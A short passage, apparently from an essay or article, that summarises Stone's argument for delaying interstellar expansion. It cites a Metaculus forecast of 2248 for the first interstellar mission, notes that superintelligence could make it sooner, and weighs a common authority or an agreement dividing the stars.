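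A common authority might prevent that, and so might an agreement that divided the stars and limited what anyone could send to them. Stone cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that puts the median date for the first interstellar mission at 2248, but superintelligence could make that happen much sooner. He would prefer people to reflect for a long time before they begin to spread beyond the solar system. They would lose little by waiting, since they could use the stars for billions of years, but every power able to launch would have to wait.
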